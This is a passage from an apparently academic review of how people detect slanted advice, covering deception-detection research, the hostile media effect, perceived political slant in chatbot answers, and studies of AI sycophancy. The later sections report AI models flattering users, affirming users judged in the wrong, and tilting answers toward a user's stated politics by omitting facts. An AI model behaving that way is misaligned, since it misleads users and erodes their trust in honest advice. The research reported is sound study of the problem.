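Recognising an advertisement may not be enough to change what a reader thinks of the product or whether they intend to buy it. Eisend and colleagues separated two parts of persuasion knowledge, recognising content as advertising and understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, people who better understood the persuasive intent thought less of the brand (a standardised effect of −0.33), while recognition had almost no effect (−0.02). The model rests on correlations, so it can't establish that understanding caused the lower opinions.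 Sponsorship notices had no clear effect on whether people intended to buy.

### What a seller's silence implies

A seller can also slant advice by leaving something out. According to economic theory, this shouldn't work on rational buyers who know that sellers can cheaply prove how good their product is and cannot lie about it.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested the theory with a three-player game. A sender sees a number drawn at random from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully to two receivers or stay silent. Each receiver then guesses the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and the sender earns more when the guesses are high.

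If every sender stays silent, the receivers' best guess is 3, the average, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. Once those senders reveal their numbers, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess falls to 2. A sender with a 3 now does better to reveal it, which lowers the best guess to 1.5, so a sender with a 2 reveals it too. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so receivers should treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

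In the experiment, many senders with numbers above 1 stayed silent, and receivers on average significantly overestimated the hidden numbers. Such overestimates can make silence the better choice for a sender. Under the game's rules, a sender with a 2 earns about 17 points by revealing it, but about 38 by staying silent if both receivers then guess 2.5.

The receivers were still wary enough of silence that senders with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often. Montero and Sheth also tried two changes that might have helped. In one version, the two receivers could discuss their guesses for up to a minute. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the receivers were customers. Neither change made a significant difference to the guesses.

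There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Montero and Sheth cite research by Brown and colleagues (2012) on films that studios released without showing them to critics first. Filmgoers seem not to have fully taken this as a sign that the films were bad.

Listeners usually face a harder problem than these receivers did. The receivers could see from a blank on the screen that the sender was hiding a number, and they knew which numbers were possible and what the sender wanted. In the earlier example of two device-protection plans, the adviser who recommends Aster never mentions that only Boreal covers liquid damage, and the customer gets no sign that anything has been left out. The customer has to think of liquid damage unprompted before drawing the right conclusion from the adviser's silence.

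### Judging honesty from manner

People are only slightly better than chance at judging whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people made such judgments without training or equipment. Typically half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 54% of the time. They judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be deceptive.

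Treating those two figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) ≈ −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

and a criterion of about 0.18. So people barely separated lies from truths, and they leaned slightly towards belief.

Paying people to spot lies doesn't seem to make them good at it. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos in which they either told the truth or lied about a news event, and they earned money if viewers believed them. The viewers also earned money for judging correctly, but they did little better than chance.

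Hartwig and Bond, in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), concluded from four meta-analyses that lies are hard to detect mainly because liars behave much like honest people. Another explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, which is a poor guide. But if Hartwig and Bond are right, teaching listeners better signs would help only a little. Bond and DePaulo also found that people who are motivated to be believed look more deceptive, so an honest adviser who badly needs the client's business may come across as a liar.

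### What the 54% figure shows

Bond and DePaulo themselves argue against concluding that people are simply bad at detecting lies. They divide the average margin over chance by how much accuracy varies from judge to judge, which gives an effect size, d, of about 0.40. (This d is a different measure from d′.) That is a medium-sized effect, larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists have studied. The ability is therefore real, but d doesn't measure how useful it is. If every judge scored between 53% and 55%, d would be huge, yet no judge would be reliable.

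The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest, and usually don't consider that someone might be lying until something triggers suspicion. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. Levine thinks this default serves people well because most of what they hear is honest.

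It also means that accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), the published summary of the meta-analysis, puts accuracy at 61% for truths and 47% for lies. If p is the share of statements that are true, and these rates stay the same, then

overall accuracy = 0.61p + 0.47(1 − p)

People's accuracy in telling truths from lies is 54% when they hear equal numbers of each. It rises to about 60% if nine statements in ten are true, and falls to about 48% if only one in ten is. The 54% figure therefore partly reflects the even mix that experimenters choose. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this point in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. If nine statements in ten are true, a listener who believes everything is right 90% of the time, far more often than one who tries to judge each statement. But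 that listener never catches a lie, which matters a great deal if the lie is about where to put a pension.

Levine also objects that the experiments take away what people normally use to catch liars. Participants judge a stranger's statement on the spot, with no documents to check and nobody to ask. In ordinary life, people often discover a lie later, from evidence or a confession. On this view, the 54% figure measures how well people read a stranger's manner, and they can do much better with good evidence. But participants also have an advantage in the experiments, because being asked whether someone is lying gives them a reason to consider it. Without the question, people would probably catch fewer than 47% of lies as they hear them.

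Researchers disagree on why people lean towards belief. *The Source of the Truth Bias* tested the idea that belief is a quick first reaction which people correct if they have time to think. Three experiments found no link between the bias and the time available, and a fourth suggested that people believe statements that seem internally consistent. These results make it harder to extend Campbell and Kirmani's explanation from flattery to lies, since they imply that giving listeners more time wouldn't necessarily make them more suspicious.

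### Is slant harder to detect than a lie?

Slant made entirely of true statements is probably harder to detect than a lie. Checking the adviser's claims against the contract exposes a lie but not an omission, and a customer who finds every claim about Aster correct may trust the adviser more afterwards. A set of true points in Aster's favour also contains no contradictions that might raise suspicion.

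The adviser may feel no need to hide anything. Bond and DePaulo observe that people who deceive tend to regard exaggeration, omission and half-truths as a normal part of social life. Someone who has said only true things has even less reason to feel guilty. This lack of guilt probably makes slant only a little harder to detect, because people are so poor at detecting even outright lies from a speaker's manner that they could hardly do worse.

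However, a listener can uncover an omission by asking questions. If the customer asks whether Aster covers liquid damage, the adviser has to admit that it doesn't, dodge the question or tell a lie that the contract will expose. A customer who hasn't thought of liquids can still ask what Boreal does better. A customer might also grow suspicious on hearing four points for Aster and none for Boreal. But an honest adviser sounds the same when one plan really is better in every respect, so customers who rely on this sign will wrongly accuse some honest advisers.

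A customer who learns that the shop earns more on Aster has just as much reason to doubt the recommendation if the adviser chose the facts selectively as if the adviser lied about the plans. True but slanted advice should therefore be harder to detect than lies for listeners who examine what the adviser says, but no harder for those who think about what the adviser gains.

The experiments described here can't settle the matter, because Montero and Sheth's senders could hide a number but not lie about it, while Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis covers judgments of lies and truths. A direct test would have the same adviser conceal the same fact from two groups, by lying to one and keeping quiet with the other, and tell a third group the whole truth.

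## Seeing slant in balanced sources: the hostile media effect

People can miss slant, as when readers take an advertisement for a news article or customers overlook an omission, but they can also see slant where there is none. Committed partisans often do this with the news, and people on each side tend to think the same report favours the other. Researchers call this the hostile media effect.

### Six news reports about Beirut

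In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, Sabra and Chatila, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it, taken from six programmes on three networks. Of the students, some of whom were recruited through pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students already disagreed about the events, on average assigning Israel 22% and 57% of the responsibility respectively.

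After watching, the students rated the coverage. These are some of their average answers:

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
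| Neutral viewers whom the coverage would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

At least one camp was wrong, because the same 36 minutes cannot be biased both for and against Israel overall. If the coverage was fair, both camps saw a slant that did not exist. If it leaned one way, one camp noticed a real slant and the other got its direction wrong. Vallone and colleagues could not say which had happened because they had no independent measure of fairness.

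The neutral students' average ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, but Vallone and colleagues advise against using these ratings to judge which side saw the coverage more accurately. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. And the neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two camps.

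Studies of advice in which every participant receives slanted advice can find misses but not false alarms like these.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate, so the researchers then looked for an issue that aroused more passion.

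### Why partisans see hostility

Partisans might remember the parts of a report that hurt their side better than the parts that help it. They might also classify the same sentence differently, so a remark that seems neutral to one side seems like an attack to the other. Or they might agree about what a report contains but disagree about what a fair report would contain. Lee Ross, who co-wrote the Beirut study, explained this last possibility to the Washington Post by saying that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think a person who calls it grey is biased.

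The Beirut study suggests that Ross's explanation is correct but incomplete. When Vallone and colleagues statistically controlled for how favourable each student thought the content was, the two camps still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair, so they were applying different standards. They also disagreed about the content itself. Pro-Arab students counted 42% of the references to Israel as favourable, while pro-Israeli students counted only 16%. Each camp expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side, although partisans would presumably rather believe the opposite.

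The students answered from memory, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the effect came from what they remembered and how much from how they classified it. Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004), in *Why Partisans See Mass Media as Biased*, tested all three explanations on supporters and opponents of genetically modified food. Only differences in classification accounted for the effect. The study covered only one topic, however, and different standards of fairness may matter more when partisans believe that one side is guilty of a massacre.

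The source matters too. In another experiment on genetically modified food, Gunther and Schmitt gave partisans the same text but told some that it came from a national newspaper and others that a college student had written it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, partisans saw the newspaper story as hostile to their side, but the effect disappeared for the student essay and reversed on some measures. Readers' beliefs and the text itself cannot fully explain the effect, because both were the same in the two conditions.

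*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) describes Gunther and Schmitt's explanation, which is that a newspaper reaches many people and a student essay does not. Partisans may worry about how a news report will sway the public and so read it more defensively. This would also explain why partisans see ambiguous news as hostile even though they have found support in ambiguous research. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies with mixed results, and each side came away more convinced that it was right.

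Among the Beirut students, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students. A well-informed partisan can think of more facts that a report should have included. That knowledge is useful for catching a seller's omission, but every short report leaves out a great deal, so a partisan who looks for omissions will always find some. The more knowledgeable students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or emotional involvement mattered more.

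### How large the effect is

Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies in 2011 and found an average effect of r = 0.296, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.367. The effect was larger among people who were more involved in the issue, but it also appeared among those who were not very involved. It did not differ reliably between newspapers and television, or between experiments and surveys.

Krismer criticises Hansen and Kim's statistical methods and choice of studies. For example, some of the surveys they included asked about news coverage in general, so nobody could check whether that coverage was balanced. Krismer's own meta-analysis covers only experiments in which two opposed groups rated the same material. Across 23 studies, the groups' average ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average pro-Arab viewer would rate a programme as more pro-Israeli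 than about 75% of pro-Israeli viewers would. Despite the criticism, Hansen and Kim's result is close to Krismer's: their correlation corresponds to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations if the two groups are equally large.

The Beirut students differed by far more, roughly 2.3 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics that Vallone and colleagues report. Many of them were activists rating coverage of a recent massacre, so their results are a poor guide to how ordinary readers judge ordinary news. Krismer found no significant difference by involvement, but 23 studies may be too few to detect one.

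### When the source really does lean

Few reports are perfectly balanced, and researchers can rarely prove that one is. Many therefore study coverage that leans one way. Partisans on both sides may agree about the direction of the slant, but those it favours see less of it, which is called the relative hostile media effect. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media* points out the danger that people will fail to recognise a slant they agree with.

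Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, measured both versions of the effect. They showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Donald Trump, of which five were hostile to him, five neutral and five favourable. Some participants saw the byline of a staff reporter, some that of an "automated journalism algorithm", and some both. They rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour). The average ratings for the two single bylines were:

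| Headlines | Reporter: Trump's opponents | Reporter: Trump's supporters | Algorithm: Trump's opponents | Algorithm: Trump's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to Trump | −1.98 | −2.91 | −1.95 | −3.02 |
| Neutral | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Favourable to Trump | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.73 |

Trump's supporters always rated the headlines as less favourable to him than his opponents did. But both groups put the hostile, neutral and favourable headlines in the same order, with large differences between them, so partisans could still tell the three kinds apart. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change of criterion than a loss of sensitivity. Partisans need little evidence to call a report biased against them and a lot to call it biased in their favour, so they raise false alarms about balanced reports and miss friendly slants. However, the researchers sorted the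 headlines using ratings from 90 other people, so "neutral" means only that the headline seemed neutral to those earlier readers.

### Why partisans trust their own perception

A partisan who knew about the hostile media effect could try to allow for it. Two related findings suggest that few will.

Ross and other psychologists use the term naive realism for people's conviction that they see the world as it is, and so anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross (1995) compared what partisans on issues such as abortion believed with what they assumed others believed. Partisans overestimated how far apart the two sides were. They also thought ideology had influenced their own views less than other people's, including their allies'. Someone who thinks this way sees a report that gives the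 other side equal room as a distortion of plain facts.

The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described several biases to participants, including the tendency to see the media as hostile to one's own cause. Participants rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average were told that such ratings are often inflated, but still insisted that theirs were accurate. Telling partisans about the hostile media effect may therefore mainly give them a new explanation for their opponents' complaints about media bias.

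### News with a machine's byline

If partisans see hostility partly because they suspect journalists of taking sides, they might see less of it in news from a machine. Many people believe machines have no opinions, an assumption communication researchers call the machine heuristic.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,197 Americans in total. All read the same article on gun regulation, which gave three arguments for regulation and three against and appeared to come from *USA Today*. The byline named a journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the author seemed to take a side. The AI byline lowered their ratings by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, while the joint byline made no reliable difference overall.

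The AI byline lowered perceived bias only among people with negative or moderate views of AI, although the researchers had expected the largest effect among people who liked AI. They suggest that the article was better than these skeptical or moderate readers expected from a machine. Both experiments took place in autumn 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so readers today might not be as surprised.

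Jia and Liu found no such benefit. The gap between Trump's supporters and opponents was somewhat larger under the algorithm's byline than under the reporter's, though the difference was not significant for the slanted headlines. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, another experiment on political news, people considered AI journalists less biased than human ones but trusted them less.

Even if a machine byline makes partisans less suspicious of balanced articles, it could also make them more likely to miss real slant in machine-written articles.

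### What Americans see in chatbots' political answers

Slanted chatbots can shift people's political opinions, so researchers have begun to ask whether users notice the slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

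The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer favoring abolition on the grounds that execution leaves no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and raters saw it as left-leaning.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. Raters saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, where they saw the least. They saw the second most in models from Elon Musk's company xAI, although xAI promotes its models as unbiased.

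*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a later round of ratings, with models released by late summer 2025. Raters now placed xAI's Grok furthest to the left. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models.

The researchers also instructed models to answer neutrally. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and one from a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. Raters saw less slant in the neutral answers and trusted them more. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans.

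Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted, and concludes that Americans want neutral answers more than answers that echo their views. That conclusion may be too optimistic, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Ratings of quality and neutrality would then rise together whatever the answer contained.

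A later experiment gives grounds for this worry. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues from a set of 20, then showed them one AI answer on each issue. Some were a model's default answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote others, either to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph. Participants rated the answers on approval, bias, fairness and several other qualities, and all these ratings correlated strongly with one another.

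On a scale from 0 to 1, the average approval ratings were:

| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Both sides approved of the balanced answers, which seems unlike the angry reaction of the students in the Beirut study. But the participants were ordinary survey-takers, and someone can approve of an answer while thinking it leans slightly the wrong way. Some issues provoked more resistance. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because, they said, there were no two sides to consider, so they were clearly using a different standard of fairness.

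The fairness ratings are more troubling because people rated one-sided answers that agreed with them about as fair as balanced ones, with an average difference of at most 2%. This is the relative hostile media effect in a chatbot's answers, and it resembles people's tendency to judge flattering chatbots unbiased. If a company asked only one side's supporters whether its chatbot was fair, answers slanted toward that side could score about the same as balanced ones.

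### From perceived slant to actual slant

Do the ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected show that the models really leaned left? A simple model of the ratings helps to separate what they can establish from what they cannot. Let positive numbers mean left-leaning, and suppose that

Republicans' rating = s + m + b

Democrats' rating = s + m − b

Here s is the actual slant, b is the shift caused by partisanship, and m is any error both parties share. The average of the two ratings is s + m because the partisan shift cancels out. If even Democrats give a positive rating, then s + m must be larger than b, and partisanship alone cannot explain the slant people perceive.

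In the Beirut study, by contrast, the two camps' ratings of 2.9 and 6.7 fall on opposite sides of 5, the rating for fair coverage. Their midpoint is 4.8, so on this model the coverage was close to balanced if the two camps shared no error and partisanship shifted their ratings by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful because the pro-Arab students' ratings were much further from the neutral group's than the pro-Israeli students' ratings were.

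Agreement between opposed raters is therefore good evidence when their biases would have led them to disagree. Democrats who call an answer left-leaning are going against what the hostile media effect predicts. They also didn't know which company's model had written the answer, so the company's reputation could not have influenced their rating. This makes it hard to dismiss the left-leaning ratings as Republican grievance. In Stray and colleagues' study, too, the default answers of four of the five models got more approval from the liberal side. The exception was a newer version of Grok, which got about the same approval from both sides (0.61 liberal, 0.60 conservative). The two studies asked different questions, so this doesn't show that Grok's slant had changed.

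However, averaging does not remove m, the shared error. Raters from both parties may have expected a left-wing slant because they had heard that chatbots lean left. They also judge by the American political centre, so an answer that looks left-wing to them might look moderate elsewhere. And they may mistake a cautious tone for balanced content, even when an answer leaves out one side's best argument. Models instructed to be neutral used more ambivalent words, so part of the improvement in ratings could come from the wording alone.

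Questions of fact cause a different problem, because an accurate answer may look slanted to people who have the facts wrong. Harrison reports Hall's warning that what users consider neutral may not be correct. Hall's example is from 2024, when Google's Gemini would not answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions that depend on values. But Hall also says that such questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so there is no independent standard for checking the ratings.

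Raters from opposing sides are most likely to miss the same slant when it is unrelated to what they disagree about. For example, Democrats and Republicans shopping for a device-protection plan have no reason to disagree about a chatbot that hides its sponsor's interest. If both groups call its advice fair, their agreement is little better evidence of fairness than one group's opinion. Checking for this kind of slant requires either raters with opposing interests in the purchase, such as employees of rival companies selling the plans, or someone who knows what each plan covers.

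Disagreement between people on opposite sides of an issue can reveal slant. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the two sides' approval differed by 0.26 to 0.28 for one-sided answers and by only 0.01 for balanced ones. People who agreed with a one-sided answer hardly noticed that it was less fair, but the gap in approval made the slant clear. To measure that gap, a company has to know where its raters stand on each issue, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not record.

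## Advice slanted toward what the listener already thinks

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people rated one-sided answers that agreed with them about as fair as balanced ones. Those participants got agreeable answers by chance, but a chatbot that has picked up a user's opinion from the conversation can tilt every answer toward it. Each user then gets the slant they are least likely to object to. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings.

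Unlike a paid adviser's slant, sycophancy changes direction with the listener. A chatbot that leans left for left-wing users and right for right-wing ones may have no slant on average. To detect its sycophancy, a tester has to ask the same question while varying what the user seems to believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a simple example. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", is likely to get an affirming answer, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

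The Brazilian news service Agência FAPESP reports a larger test of this kind, in which researchers told 21 models about a user's political stance. All 21 shifted their answers toward that stance, though by very different amounts. The answers left out facts but contained no factual errors.

### Judging bias from one's own position

Research on the hostile media effect suggests that people judge bias partly by how far a source is from their own view. If so, slant toward the listener's view should be unusually hard to notice. For example, if opinions on a policy run from −10 to +10, the evidence supports 0, and the listener is at +4, advice at +4 may seem less biased to the listener than advice at 0.

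| Advice | Actual slant | Distance from the listener's view |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0) | 0 | 4 |
| Tilted toward the listener (+4) | 4 | 0 |
| Tilted away from the listener (−4) | 4 | 8 |

Listeners who judged slant only by how far advice was from their own views would do worse than chance. If they called 30% of balanced answers slanted but only 10% of answers slanted toward their views, d′ would be −0.76, and their calling an answer slanted would be evidence that it was balanced.

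People probably don't judge a machine's bias only by how far its views are from their own. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* describes an experiment in which about a thousand people rated the bias of an automated fact-checking system. They saw a more accurate system as less biased, while their own stance on the issue had only a slight, statistically insignificant effect. The effect of stance was stronger among people who trusted AI less. These findings may not apply to chatbots, which often assess the user rather than other people's claims.

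### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human judges. They measured the share of answers that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that explicitly took a side.

| Material | Humans | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
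| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | no comparison | 47% |

The article's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The rates also leave out many answers, because they count only those that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. For the median model, only 885 answers to the advice requests did so.

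Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The forum had blamed the person who wrote each post, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Participants, who did not know the forum's verdict, read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to endorse users about as often as commercial products do or to disapprove.

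On seven-point scales, the agreeable replies changed the average answers as follows, compared with the disapproving ones:

| | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

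People nevertheless thought better of the agreeable advice. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, and in the first vignette study and the live chats they were 13% more inclined to return for more advice. In those two studies, they also trusted the chatbot's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. They often described agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants thought better of a reply when they were told a person had written it, but it influenced them about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

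The agreeable replies had a larger effect on people who thought their source was objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that seeing a source as objective makes the harm worse. But participants could only judge the source after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because the reply had convinced them.

The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply. The ratings therefore show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but not that they prefer flattery to an even-handed answer. A neutral condition would have been hard to create, because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

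In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the agreeable verdict was correct for them. The chatbot was slanted because it approved of nearly everyone. If two flatmates separately described the same quarrel to it, it would probably tell both that they had acted reasonably, and neither could tell that the other had heard the same. The agreeable replies were also slanted by omission, since they were less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

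### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked about bias directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, some with one told to question their views, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

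Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though each had instructions to respond the same way whatever the user's opinion was. An opponent and a supporter of gun control would both have found the agreeable chatbot sympathetic, but neither could see that it would also have supported the opposite view.

The agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeable chatbots raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while disagreeable ones lowered extremity by 2.28. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief chat. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although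 the researchers had expected it to.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or challenged the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for the change in how extreme people's views were, and validation accounted for their enjoyment. Users who learned to distrust compliments would therefore be guarding against the part that persuades them less.

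People can usually tell when a chatbot is agreeing with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could say after a conversation whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. They recognised disagreement less reliably, perhaps because the chatbots were polite about it. But an honest adviser also agrees with someone who is right, so to recognise agreement as slant, a listener has to suspect that the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite opinion too.

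### What lets people notice flattery

Some people do suspect this. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half got a chatbot that began with a balanced view and then moved toward the user's, and the rest got one that stayed balanced. Within each half, some chatbots were warm and enthusiastic and others were neutral and detached. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, with questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please its users. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were:

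| | Moved toward the user's view | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Detached chatbot | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the warm chatbot seem less authentic and the detached one more authentic. In Sun and Wang's statistical model, lower authenticity was associated with lower trust. One man who had used a warm, agreeable chatbot compared it to a "yes man". This finding is an exception to the pattern in the larger studies, but the evidence for it is weak, because each of the four groups had only about 56 people and the interaction between warmth and agreement was only modestly significant (p = 0.033).

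Averaged over both tones, whether a chatbot agreed with participants made no difference to how authentic they found it. Agreement did make them less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and both effects were associated with more trust. None of the chatbots significantly changed participants' attitudes to self-driving cars.

Sun and Wang also asked participants whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match their own. The average answer was 4.58 for chatbots that had and 4.01 for those that had not, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so participants could tell the two apart only weakly. One participant who noticed the agreement explained it in a flattering way, thinking the chatbot had agreed because "I was making good points" and not because of its programming.

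People are far better at detecting this slant in someone else's conversation than in their own. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. In one study, 291 people each read a conversation in which a chatbot either flattered a user or challenged them. The flattering chatbots were rated 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic, so the average flattering chatbot scored higher than about 99% of the challenging ones. In a second study with 295 people and new conversations, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations.

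This fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that observers saw through a salesperson's compliment more readily than customers did. An observer also has no stake in whether the user's opinion is right. But Rehani and colleagues gave their readers an easier task, because a chatbot that challenges a user stands out more than one that stays balanced, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two studies comes from being an observer.

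The questionnaire has three parts, which relate to trust in quite different ways:

| Part of the scale | What the chatbot does | Correlation with trust, first study | Correlation with trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supports the user's view and doesn't question it | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Flatters excessively and seems eager to please | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | Seems enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 | 0.25 |

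Readers distrusted fawning, but whether a chatbot ever questioned the user made little difference to their trust. This may explain Sun and Wang's result, since agreement from a warm chatbot can look like fawning, while the same agreement from a detached one can look like a considered opinion. If so, people mostly notice flattery by its manner, and a developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts would make the slant harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the slant would still influence people, because their agreeable replies were about as influential in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one.

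### A model of accommodating advice

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. This gives the AI a reason to tilt its advice toward what the person would like to believe. Sophisticated listeners expect the tilt and allow for it, while naive ones underestimate it.

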